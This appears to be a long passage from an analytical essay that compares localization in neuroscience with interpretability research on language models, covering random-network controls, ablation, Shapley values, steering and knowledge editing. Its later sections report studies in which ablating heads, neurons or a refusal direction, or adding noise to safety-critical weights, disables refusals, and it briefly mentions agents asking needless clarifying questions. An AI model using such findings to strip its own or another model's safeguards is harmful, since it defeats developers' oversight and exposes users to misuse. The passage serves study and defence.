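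If the models had a single language network, the circuits for grammar and word use should have shared most of their connections. The median overlap was 0.15 between pairs of these circuits and 0.11 between one of them and a circuit from the other group, by the same measure Chu and colleagues used for heads and neurons. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 26 connections at an overlap of 0.15 and 20 at 0.11. But the circuits for grammar and word use performed each other's tasks better than they performed the other five tasks, so they may share some mechanism despite sharing few connections.

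### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotional scenes. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests. If a scan contains 50,000 voxels and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, about 50 will pass in a brain with no activity. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests removes nearly all of these false results.

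Interpretability researchers can test a method on a network with random weights, much as brain researchers tested fMRI analysis on a dead salmon. Such a network has learned nothing, so any concept they find in it comes from the method, the network's design or the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs this test on the language model BERT. With random weights, some of BERT's activity still correlated with whether a movie review was positive or negative, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance.

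Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, but the probe still succeeds. A random network still turns each word into its own vector. The vector for "awful" is arbitrary but the same in every review, and some trace of it survives the random layers. A probe trained on enough labeled reviews can learn to associate this trace with negative reviews, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

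Other methods fail in similar ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites published cases in which maps of the most influential parts of an image still looked plausible after researchers randomized the network's weights. In other cases, researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate concepts, and found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights. Even some methods that intervene on a network can produce explanations of random networks.

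The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks and compare the results:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. In a test on 1,000 movie-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT were much more accurate than guessing. Yet no layer differed significantly from 100 random versions of the model, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

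The test shows only that the probe's accuracy was not evidence that training had given BERT a representation of sentiment. It doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment or grammar. Many words reveal the sentiment of a review or their own part of speech, so probes can do well even on random networks, which makes those networks a hard baseline to beat. A simple probe applied to the average of all word positions may also miss what the layers add.

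Another experiment measured how much the word vectors and the layers each contribute. Using a small model, Pythia-160M, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add geographical information, but most of what a probe finds is already in the word vectors. Hollowell similarly found that much of the information about the pleasantness of emotion words was already present in Gemma's embedding table.

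Several controls of this kind are possible, and each rules out a different explanation if the trained model clearly does better.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The probe is fitting noise |
| Randomize all the weights | The network's design and the words in the input are enough |
| Randomize the layers but keep the word vectors | The information was already in the word vectors |
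| Use an earlier version of the model | The model had the information before the latest training |
| Rotate the activations at random | An arbitrary direction works as well as a single neuron |

An earlier version of the model is an especially useful comparison for claims about safety. If a harm probe works equally well before and after safety training, the training did not create the representation the probe detects. Claims about single neurons can be tested by rotating the activations, which mixes the neurons together but keeps all the information, so a linear probe can do as well as before. If individual neurons look just as meaningful after the rotation, the original neurons had no special role.

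Most of these controls take little compute. Several require at most one extra run of the model, and 20 random versions are enough to reach a *p* of 0.048. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. A probe for deception could easily beat one and still respond to fiction, because the comparison doesn't test which other concepts activate the probe. Researchers need examples of those concepts to test that. The controls also don't supply the prior or show whether the network uses the information that a probe finds.

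Researchers can intervene on a network to test whether it uses some information, but several explanations may fit the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input that is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If either part is held at 0, the other still reproduces the network's behavior perfectly. Two researchers could therefore report different minimal circuits for the same behavior, one containing only A and the other only B.

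In this case, if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation based only on B would not predict. Doing the same to B rules out an explanation based only on A, so the correct account must include both. But in a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose them.

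## Does damage to one part show where a function sits?

Researchers who want to know what a part of the brain does often study people who have lost it. S.M., who lost both amygdalae, is the best-known case for a fear center, because Feinstein and colleagues could not frighten her with snakes, spiders or a haunted house. About two years after publishing that result, some of the same researchers gave her air high in carbon dioxide, and she panicked. Her brain apparently had another way to produce fear, which the earlier experiments had not triggered.

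### Different parts, same job

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output, and argued in 2001 that it occurs throughout biology. The genetic code is the classic example, since several different codons (three-letter units of the code) specify the same amino acid.

Redundancy, by contrast, means having copies of the same part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat with two engines, which are redundant, to one with sails and oars, which are degenerate. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, but a lack of wind stops only the sails. Degenerate parts often can do only some of the same jobs. Oars will get a boat out of a harbor but probably not across an ocean, so removing the sails might not matter on a short trip but matter a great deal on a long one.

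*Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a small circuit of neurons, studied by Eve Marder, that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Two simulated versions of this circuit had completely different ion channels and synapses but fired in the same pattern. Recordings confirmed that real animals also keep the same rhythm despite differences in structure. A researcher who found that one animal's rhythm depended on a particular synapse could therefore be wrong to expect the same in another animal.

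### Panic without an amygdala

Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) describes the experiment in which S.M., two other patients with amygdala damage and 12 healthy volunteers inhaled 35% carbon dioxide through a mask. The gas makes the blood more acidic, and the amygdala can trigger panic when it senses this possible sign of suffocation, so the researchers expected the patients to stay calm. Instead, all three were afraid of suffocating and dying, including S.M., who had not felt fear since childhood. The patients also felt more fear and panic than the healthy volunteers did.

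This refutes the claim that all fear requires the amygdala, but it doesn't show that another region can do everything the amygdala does. If one could, S.M. should have been afraid of the snakes too. A more modest reading is that the brain has at least two routes to fear, one for threats that people see or hear, which needs the amygdala, and one for danger signals from inside the body, which can work without it. The routes are degenerate in the sense that either can produce fear, but they detect different kinds of danger. LeDoux told Nature that there was very little evidence that the amygdala generated conscious fear in the first place.

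The other two patients were identical twins, A.M. and B.G., who provide better evidence that one brain can compensate for damage that another can't. *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala* (Becker, Mihov and colleagues) reports that their lesions measured 1.12 and 1.15 cubic centimeters when they were 36. In both twins, the disease had destroyed the whole basolateral amygdala and spared small parts of the rest. Three years later, in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race.

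| Test | A.M. | B.G. |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recognizing fearful faces (16% in healthy women) | Not significantly different from healthy women | 92% |
| Stronger startle while viewing frightening pictures | Yes | No |
| People in social network (9 to 37 in healthy women) | 17 | 9 |
| Panic after inhaling carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes |
| Panic after isoproterenol (4 of 15 healthy women) | No | Yes |

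Becker and colleagues used brain scans to look for an explanation. A.M.'s left premotor cortex and both inferior parietal lobules responded more strongly to fearful faces than those of healthy women, while B.G.'s did not. These areas belong to the proposed mirror-neuron system, which is active both when people perform an action and when they watch someone else perform it. The researchers suggest that this system compensates for A.M.'s damaged amygdalae.

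That explanation depends on a reverse inference. The strong responses could be a result of recognizing fear rather than the means of recognizing it, and the premotor cluster was only four voxels. A more direct test would briefly disrupt the premotor area with magnetic pulses. If A.M. then failed to recognize fear while healthy women still could, her recognition would depend on that area in a way theirs does not.

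The isoproterenol results complicate the idea that A.M. kept her fear and B.G. lost hers. Both became more anxious, but only B.G., who can't recognize fear in faces, panicked. It is not very surprising that A.M. didn't panic, since only about a quarter of the healthy women did. But she also reported no breathlessness, while every healthy woman reported some. Khalsa and colleagues take this as a sign that her ability to sense her own breathing was impaired.

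Barrett, in *Monozygotic twins with amygdala damage (AM and BG)*, states that other brain networks are compensating for A.M.'s missing amygdalae. Khalsa and colleagues are more cautious. They note that the surviving tissue might still work, that the twins' brains may have rewired, and that nobody knows exactly when the damage began or what the twins were like before it. Although the lesions are about the same size, a small difference in the surviving tissue could also matter. Still, with nearly the same damage, one twin had a severe deficit and the other had normal recognition, so a lesion's location alone may not predict what a person loses.

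### Two pathways, each sufficient

A hypothetical model with two pathways for refusing harmful requests illustrates the difficulty for lesion studies. Pathway A responds to dangerous words, and pathway B responds to the purpose of the whole request. In a test of 100 harmful requests, either pathway alone is enough for the model to refuse them all.

| Pathways left working | Requests refused |
|---|---|
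| A and B | 100 |
| A only | 100 |
| B only | 100 |
| Neither | 0 |

This arrangement can lead researchers into two opposite errors. Someone who ablates one pathway at a time will conclude that neither contributes to refusal, though both do. Someone who starts with both pathways off and switches on A will see refusals rise from 0 to 100, and may conclude that A is the only refusal pathway. Patching a signal into a model that lacks it carries the same risk. If the behavior were deception, a developer who made the second error might delete A, declare the problem solved and leave B in place.

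The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, gives both pathways credit. Researchers add the parts in every possible order, record how much each part improves the result when it joins, and average over the orders. If *v* is the share of requests refused with a given set of pathways working, A's value is

½ [*v*(A) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

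B's value is also ½, by the same calculation. But both values would still be ½ if refusal needed both pathways at once. Then *v*(A) and *v*(B) would be 0, and A's value would be ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½. In that model, ablating either pathway would end refusal. The weight-transplant experiment was closer to this second case, since groups of layers restored few refusals individually but many together. A researcher who reports Shapley values therefore also has to report what happened when each part was missing.

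Shapley values can also make important parts look minor. If any one of 15 layers were enough for a behavior, each would have a value of only 1/15. An exact calculation would require testing all 32,768 combinations of layers. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-2-7b-chat, testing every pair alone would take more than half a million ablations, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

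### Overdetermination and self-repair

The table of refusals doesn't show whether both pathways are active in the intact model. They might both be active on every harmful request. Philosophers call this causal overdetermination, and their usual example is two marksmen whose bullets hit the victim at the same moment. The victim would have died even if only one of them, no matter which, had fired.

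Alternatively, B might stay inactive until A fails. In that case A alone causes refusals in the intact model, even though ablating it doesn't stop them. A researcher can distinguish these cases by recording B's activity before and after ablating A. Refusal was overdetermined if B was already active, whereas B is a backup if it becomes active only after the ablation.

In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described self-repair, something like a backup, in language models. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda confirmed it on a larger scale in 2024, as Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) recount in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*.

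A model can partly compensate for a lost part without learning or changing its weights. Suppose two attention heads add 4 and 2 to the score of a possible next word, and a later MLP subtracts half of the total, leaving a final score of 3. If a researcher ablates the first head, the total is only 2, so the MLP subtracts 1 and the final score is 1. Removing the head lowers the score by only 2, even though the head had added 4. A damaged brain may instead compensate through lasting reorganization, but both kinds of compensation can hide what the lost part used to do.

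### One wrong sign in five models

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether knowing where a model makes a decision is enough to change that decision. They chose a small one, whether to write a plus or a minus in the middle of a calculation. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. It got every product and sum right but wrote one minus where it needed a plus, so it answered 323 instead of 83.

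The researchers collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models. The problems involved either determinants of four-by-four matrices or integration by parts, a calculus technique that introduces a new minus sign with each use. The researchers used 1,000 of the solutions to choose layers, directions and thresholds, and fixed these choices before scoring the other 2,253.

In each test, the researchers replayed a model's own solution up to the sign and measured the lead, which is the score (logit) of the sign the model had written minus that of the other sign. Each additional point of lead multiplies the odds of the written sign by about 2.7. To see where the decision formed, they decoded the residual stream after every layer and found where the lead was largest. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors with a clear lead, depending on the model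 and task. They then calculated how much each layer's MLP added to the lead and selected the late layers that seemed to produce the sign.

They steered the models by computing a direction for "minus" and subtracting it at those layers whenever a model had written a minus. The table shows how often the strongest standard dose turned a minus into a plus in an incorrect solution.

| Model | Determinant errors that peaked late | Signs changed, determinants | Signs changed, integration by parts |
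|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 3% | 4% |

On the held-out solutions alone, success ranged from 4% for Phi-4 to 93% for Llama on integration by parts, but the 93% is 13 of only 14 cases. A random direction of the same size changed 1 sign in 923, so the effect was specific to the minus direction.

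Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons for Phi-4's resistance to steering. The first is the size of the wrong sign's lead over the right one. On determinants, the median lead was 17.8 points, which made the wrong sign more than 50 million times as likely. Median leads in the other models were mostly below 8. Steering removed a little under half of Phi-4's lead, which was rarely enough to change the sign. In the first batch, only the two signs with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75, changed.

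The other reason is that about 15 of Phi-4's late layers contribute to the sign. The two layers the researchers steered supplied only 19% of the MLPs' total push toward the wrong sign on determinants, and 26% on integration by parts. When the researchers ablated all 15 layers together, the average lead on determinants fell by only 1.34 points. They call the decision "over-determined twice over", by the large lead and by the number of layers that write it.

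That description claims more than the ablations show. In the two-pathway example, refusal stopped when both pathways were removed. For Phi-4, no ablation the researchers tried reliably changed its signs. The sign may be overdetermined, or it may depend on parts they didn't remove. They do have evidence that the direction matters. Subtracting it at a single layer, at four times the strongest standard dose, changed 29 of 40 wrong signs in integration by parts, while random directions had almost no effect.

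The title's claim that localization does not imply steerability depends on what counts as localization. By the researchers' measure, Phi-4 is the best-localized model, because its decisions peak late most consistently. But its sign-writing layers are spread over the last 40% of the network. If localization means that a few parts produce most of a decision, Phi-4 is poorly localized, and a localist would expect its resistance to steering. The study does show that knowing roughly how deep in the network a decision forms is a poor guide to how easily it can be changed. But all five models scored high on lateness, so that measure was unlikely to predict their differences in steerability.

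The researchers propose that the way a layer writes the sign better predicts whether steering will change it. Some layers act as stamps, which push toward minus whatever the model is writing, while others amplify whichever sign the model has already selected. They say steering changes the sign more easily when layers are stamps than when they are amplifiers. Their own results don't fit this rule well, because Llama's signs changed more often than Qwen's on both tasks, even though they call Llama a pure amplifier and Qwen the purest stamp.

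Of the 29 predictions the researchers scored, 23 held, including that Phi-4 would resist. They had set the pass marks using the first batch, so this shows that the resistance recurs on new problems, but not that they could have predicted it from location alone.

Successful steering did not make the models better at mathematics. The same intervention turned 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs on determinants into errors but changed none of its 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents the minus sign rather than a mistake.

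### Removing layers singly and together

In the sign study, the researchers also removed the component along the sign direction from one layer at a time, then from all the layers they had identified in that model together, using the same cases. They compared these joint ablations with ablations of 40 random sets of five layers. The table shows the average change in the wrong sign's lead on held-out problems.

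| Model and task | Strongest single layer | Identified layers together | Random sets of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, integration by parts | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Llama, determinants | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Qwen, determinants | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Gemma, determinants | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Mistral, determinants | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi-4, determinants | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |

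In Qwen, removing the five layers together had more than five times the effect of removing the strongest one alone. It changed 24 of 147 wrong signs, compared with about 2 for random sets of layers. Someone who tested one layer at a time might have dismissed all five. In Phi-4, removing random layers reduced the lead far more than removing the identified ones. This is another reason to doubt that Phi-4's signs depend on the identified layers.

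Five layers that contribute separately would produce small single effects and a large joint effect, the pattern that Agarwal and colleagues interpret as self-repair. If each layer adds 1 point to the lead, removing one lowers the lead by 1 point and removing all five lowers it by 5, with no compensation. Self-repair should make the joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects.

Self-repair should make the effect of removing several layers together larger than the sum of their separate effects, but the figures mostly don't show this. In Llama's integration problems, removing the two strongest layers separately lowers the lead by 3.46 and 2.62. These add up to 6.08, most of the joint effect of 7.09. Qwen's determinants are the exception. The strongest layer has an effect of 0.46 and the next strongest 0.42, so the five single effects can add up to at most 2.14, slightly less than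 the joint effect of 2.52.

A part's measured contribution can also poorly predict the effect of removing it. One attention head in Phi-4 appeared to add 2.89 points to the wrong sign's lead on determinants, more than any MLP layer did. But ablating it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and that effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Conversely, some late heads in Gemma added almost nothing directly, but ablating several of them together lowered the lead on integration problems by 0.80, apparently because they affect later MLPs.

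### Finding a fact and changing it

The same question came up earlier for permanent edits to a model's weights. Developers may want to correct an outdated fact, such as which team a footballer plays for, without retraining the whole model. To find where to edit, they often use causal tracing. They add noise to the footballer's name so that the model no longer gives the right team, then restore one part's original activation and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that the places this method identifies do not predict where edits succeed.

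The mismatch may arise because causal tracing tests whether restoring a part's activation is enough to bring back an old answer, while an edit has to make a new answer override the old one. An edit might work at any layer whose output later parts use, so its success is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact in that layer.

In newer work, location has sometimes been a useful guide to where to edit a model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing pointed to the MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Edits also worked best at that token, in a range of layers that overlapped but did not exactly match the traced range. They made the final choice of layers by testing edits directly.

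An edit at the right location could still fail because of how the model generates text. Edits to one-token answers succeeded both in the models that fill in hidden words and in comparable left-to-right models. With longer answers, such as changing Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the models that fill in hidden words did much worse. The edit was computed only for the case where all of the answer's tokens were hidden, but during generation some of them could already be filled in. Park and Jo included these partly filled answers when computing the edit, which restored most of the lost performance without changing the edit's location.

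Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) obtained more mixed results in *Human Interventions as Labels*, which studied AI agents that ask needless questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when there is only one draft. In five models, they found a direction that controlled whether the agent asked or acted. Setting the residual stream's value along this direction turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions.

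They then tried to make the change permanent by training small add-on weights only in the layers where steering had worked, and compared this with ordinary training on the same corrections without restricting the layers. The localized edit won reliably in one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Ordinary training won in three others, and in Phi-4 the localized edit passed in some runs and failed in others, so finding where steering worked was not enough to determine where to train the behavior away. The researchers had also written down a rule to predict which models would suit localized editing, but both it and a revised version failed.

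In this study, a milder dose changed 75% of Phi-4's needless questions, compared with 12% to 20% in the other four models. Phi-4 may have been easier to steer here than in the sign study partly because of the method, since setting a value can overcome a large lead more easily than subtracting a fixed dose. But the contrast suggests that resistance to steering depends on the particular decision rather than on the model as a whole.

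Developers can also use redundancy as a defense. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, randomly switched off attention heads during training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually removed the neurons most important for safety while training the rest to take over. Both methods spread safety behavior over more of the model and made that behavior harder for attackers to disable by removing a few parts.

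### What single and joint ablations can establish

If ablating one part ends a behavior and comparable ablations elsewhere do not, that part is necessary for the behavior on the inputs tested. But the function may not be located there. Cutting a radio's power cord stops the music, even though the cord doesn't produce it. Similarly, the amygdala may matter to fear because it connects other regions.

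If ablating one part changes nothing, the rest of the system can work without it on those inputs. The part may still contribute when it is intact, and it may be necessary on other inputs. Even if many patients without an amygdala panicked, that would not show that the amygdala plays no role in fear in healthy people.

If a joint ablation ends a behavior more reliably than removing random sets of the same size, the behavior needs something in the set. The set may still include members that do nothing, such as one layer out of five. Researchers can test what each member contributes by restoring them one at a time. In the two-pathway example, restoring either pathway brings back all 100 refusals, so each is sufficient. If refusal needed both, restoring only one would bring back none.

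When a joint ablation fails, the reason is harder to identify. The set may be wrong, a backup may have taken over, or the effect may be too small to change the final answer. Researchers can check the last possibility by measuring the lead as well as the answer. In Phi-4, removing the sign direction from the identified MLPs while silencing certain attention heads lowered the lead by about 7 points on both tasks but changed no signs, so checking only the answers would have missed the effect.

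## Do studies of the same concept find the same place?

Two studies may place the same concept in different parts of a brain or network because their methods are noisy, with small samples, coarse measurements or arbitrary thresholds. They may also disagree because the word for the concept covers several things. "Jade", for example, is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Chemists who analyzed pieces of jade without knowing this would disagree about what it contains, and better instruments would only make the disagreement clearer.

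Researchers can estimate how much of a disagreement is noise. Suppose two teams each compute a direction for "harm", and the cosine between the directions is 0.4 (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). Each team then computes its direction twice, from separate halves of its examples, and measures how well the two versions agree. This gives each direction a reliability, *r*, and

corrected agreement = observed agreement / √(*r*₁*r*₂)

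If both reliabilities are 0.5, the corrected agreement is 0.8, so noise explains most of the difference. If both are 0.99, the corrected agreement stays at about 0.4, and the teams have measured different things. The correction can't show whether their concepts differed or their methods had different biases.

### Is fear one thing?

In 2006, Barrett argued that fear, anger and other emotions are not natural kinds. The members of a natural kind share something, such as a common mechanism, that groups them together whether or not anyone has a word for them. Gold is a natural kind because every gold atom has 79 protons. Weeds are real plants, but they are not a natural kind, because they are grouped by gardeners not wanting them rather than by any botanical property.

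If fear were a natural kind, the facial expression, heart rate, behavior and reported feeling associated with it should rise and fall together. Barrett argued that these signs correlate only weakly and that no emotion has its own distinctive bodily or brain response. On this view, people use the word "fear" for very different states, so researchers should expect brain scans of fear to give inconsistent results.

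Locationists can answer that the measurements are crude. Emotions in the laboratory are often mild, and people can hide what they feel, so weak correlations are not surprising. With a finer method, Vytal and Hamann found more consistent locations than earlier teams had. Even if "fear" covers several states, each could be a natural kind with its own circuit, just as "jade" covers two distinct minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

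Noise can't easily explain every failure to find amygdala activity. Visser, Bathelt and colleagues (2021), in *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat*, found that the amygdala responded robustly to faces but not to threats that people had learned through conditioning. The scans could therefore detect amygdala activity, although they might have missed a smaller or briefer response to learned threats.

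The most direct test of whether fear is one thing compares different fears in the same people. Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024), in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, showed 21 people clips of about 20 seconds involving heights, spiders or social threats, such as public speaking or a confrontation with police. They rated their fear after each clip. The researchers then searched small areas throughout the brain for activity patterns that predicted the ratings, and tested whether the patterns held across situations. The overwhelming majority of the predictive regions predicted fear in some situations but not others. According to Northeastern University's *Afraid of spiders?*, amygdala activity predicted fear of heights but not in some of the other situations.

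The clips also looked different, but Scimex's *Spiders or heights?*, which carries the Society for Neuroscience's press release, states that the differences go beyond simple visual or semantic ones. An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Fear Related Psychophysiological Patterns are Situation and Individual Dependent*, measured sweating and heart activity and found that the response also varied with what people feared.

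With only 21 people, chance could exaggerate this variety. Suppose a region carries information about all three fears, but the experiment has only an even chance of detecting it in each situation. The experiment would detect the region in all three situations one time in eight, in one or two of them six times in eight, and in none of them one time in eight. Of such regions detected at least once, six in seven would look situation-dependent.

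*A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* describes a pattern of brain activity that does transfer between studies. Based on scans of 67 people, the pattern predicted how strongly they rated their fear while looking at frightening pictures. It also predicted fear in 20 new people and in 31 people from an earlier study, which had used a different scanner and a different way of inducing fear. This result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues because they examined small areas, while this pattern combined activity from across the brain. A whole-brain pattern can predict several kinds of fear even if no small area responds to all of them in the same way.

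Psychologists can also use different words for states that involve the same brain circuit. They often reserve "fear" for certain and imminent danger and "anxiety" for danger that is uncertain or distant. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* reports that both kinds of threat engage the same circuit, but at different times.

### Where studies have put safety

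Claims about where safety is located in language models vary at least as much. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites studies that trace safety to 50 attention heads or to 5% of the neurons, and another in which a single neuron was enough to bypass a model's safeguards.

Even one study can report two locations for the same concept. In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined models that handle both images and text. They looked for attention heads whose removal most changed the final activations on harmful requests, and discarded those whose removal had as much effect on harmless ones. The top heads were mostly in early layers. With five of them ablated, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 59 percentage points more of the requests it had previously refused, and MiniGPT-v2-7B answered 67 points more. But in MiniGPT-v2, activations for harmful and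 harmless inputs separated most clearly around layer 15, about halfway through the model.

The researchers conclude that the models check the input for safety before they have fully processed its meaning. The early heads may instead pass on information that later layers need to detect harm. The harmful and harmless inputs also came from different datasets, so some of the separation at layer 15 may reflect differences in style.

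Three other studies cover newer models. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored each weight by how much a typical change to it would alter a judge model's rating of the answers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traced refusal through Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Both of these studies include mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much each part of OLMo-3-7B contributes to refusal at the token just before the model's answer begins.

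The table compares these claims with some from earlier sections. It covers selected studies and is not a meta-analysis, and there appears to be no such analysis of safety locations. Percentages give each layer's approximate position in the network.

| Study and model | What counted as safety | Method | Unit named | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ma and colleagues: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 | Refusing harmful requests | Ablating heads | Attention heads | Early |
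| Wang, Ma and colleagues: MiniGPT-v2 | Separating harmful from harmless inputs | Plotting activations | Layers | 50% |
| Su and colleagues: Llama-2-7b-chat | Separating harmful from harmless prompts | Comparing head outputs with a direction | Ten attention heads | Mostly 35–60% |
| Shen Li and colleagues: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | Refusing alarming but harmless questions | Amplifying layers | Layers | 20–45% |
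| Zong and colleagues: Qwen and Llama pairs | Refusing harmful requests | Copying weights | MLP blocks | 25–40% |
| Qi and colleagues: ordinary models | A judge's rating of answers | Sensitivity to weight changes | Attention value matrices, MLPs | Middle |
| Qi and colleagues: mixture-of-experts models | A judge's rating of answers | Sensitivity to weight changes | MLP experts | Late |
| Kompella and Mahajan: Sarvam-30B | Separating harmful from harmless prompts | Difference of means | Direction | 60% |
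| Kompella and Mahajan: Sarvam-30B | Producing a refusal word | Estimating each part's effect | MLP experts, opposed by attention | Last layer |
| Reblitz-Richardson: OLMo-3-7B | Refusal signal before the answer | Measuring each part's contribution | Many heads, plus MLPs | Strongest head at 50% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, one version | Difference between harmful and harmless prompts | Patching | Attention head | 95% |

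Studies define safety differently, which explains some of the spread. The three results about separating harmful from harmless input come from three different models, and all fall between 35% and 60% of the way through the layers. Results about refusing range from the early layers to the last one.

Differences in method probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Ablation can identify any part that refusal depends on, including early parts that only pass on information about the request. Measuring effects on a refusal word favors the last layers, because they influence the output most directly. Nguyen and colleagues found that whole layers had their largest effects late in all three models they studied, but they measured this by copying the residual stream from one run into another. Near the last layer, this copies almost everything that determines the next word, so the late peak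 is partly a result of the method.

Even "middle" has no fixed meaning. Nguyen and colleagues call layers 22–27 of Llama's 32 "mid-layers", although these lie about 70–85% of the way through the model, far beyond layers 8–11, which Zong and colleagues favored.

Studies also disagree about whether safety neurons are in the MLPs (also called feed-forward blocks) or in attention. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, note this split in earlier work and then search only the MLPs. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, search only attention, because they consider it more relevant to how information moves through a model. Neither search could have found the other's neurons. Researchers who look in both places tend to find that both contribute. In OLMo-3, MLPs supplied 38% of what the model's parts wrote at the decision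 token. Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 heads to account for 80% of the attention effect, and the strongest head supplied only 12%.

Qi and colleagues show how much the ranking method matters when the model and the definition stay the same. They used five methods to choose the most safety-critical 1% of weights in Llama3-8B, then added random noise to those weights. Attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time before the change, 59.1% after it with their own method, and between 28.5% and 37.6% with the other four. Adding noise to random weights barely changed the rate. The test suits their method, which they designed to predict the effect of small changes, whereas two of the others come from research on removing weights altogether. Even so, the results show that the methods disagree about which weights are most safety-critical.

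### Recognizing harm and refusing

If "safety" covers several things, researchers should be able to separate them within one model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. When a model mistakenly followed a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful instructions, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless instructions that it followed.

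Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after the instruction and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because a push toward refusing would favor "No" whether or not the model judged the instruction harmful.

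Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test, in which steering toward harmfulness flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same strength, steering toward harmfulness flipped no replies.

In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found the harm direction in the middle of the network, while the change that accompanied refusal was largest in the last layer. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.10 at every layer. Still, adding the harm direction at layer 10 for every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13%. Recognizing harm therefore seems to contribute to refusal without being the same thing. Two teams could correctly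 report different locations for safety in Sarvam, one 60% of the way through the network and the other in the last layer.

These two studies took their harmfulness and refusal directions from different token positions, so position may explain part of the difference. But *HARC* (2026) found that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported a similar structure in five model families.

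Refusal itself covers more than one behavior. In three models, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* removed a direction computed from safety refusals. Refusals of harmful requests nearly disappeared on the safety tests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests they should decline for other reasons, such as lacking the ability to carry them out.

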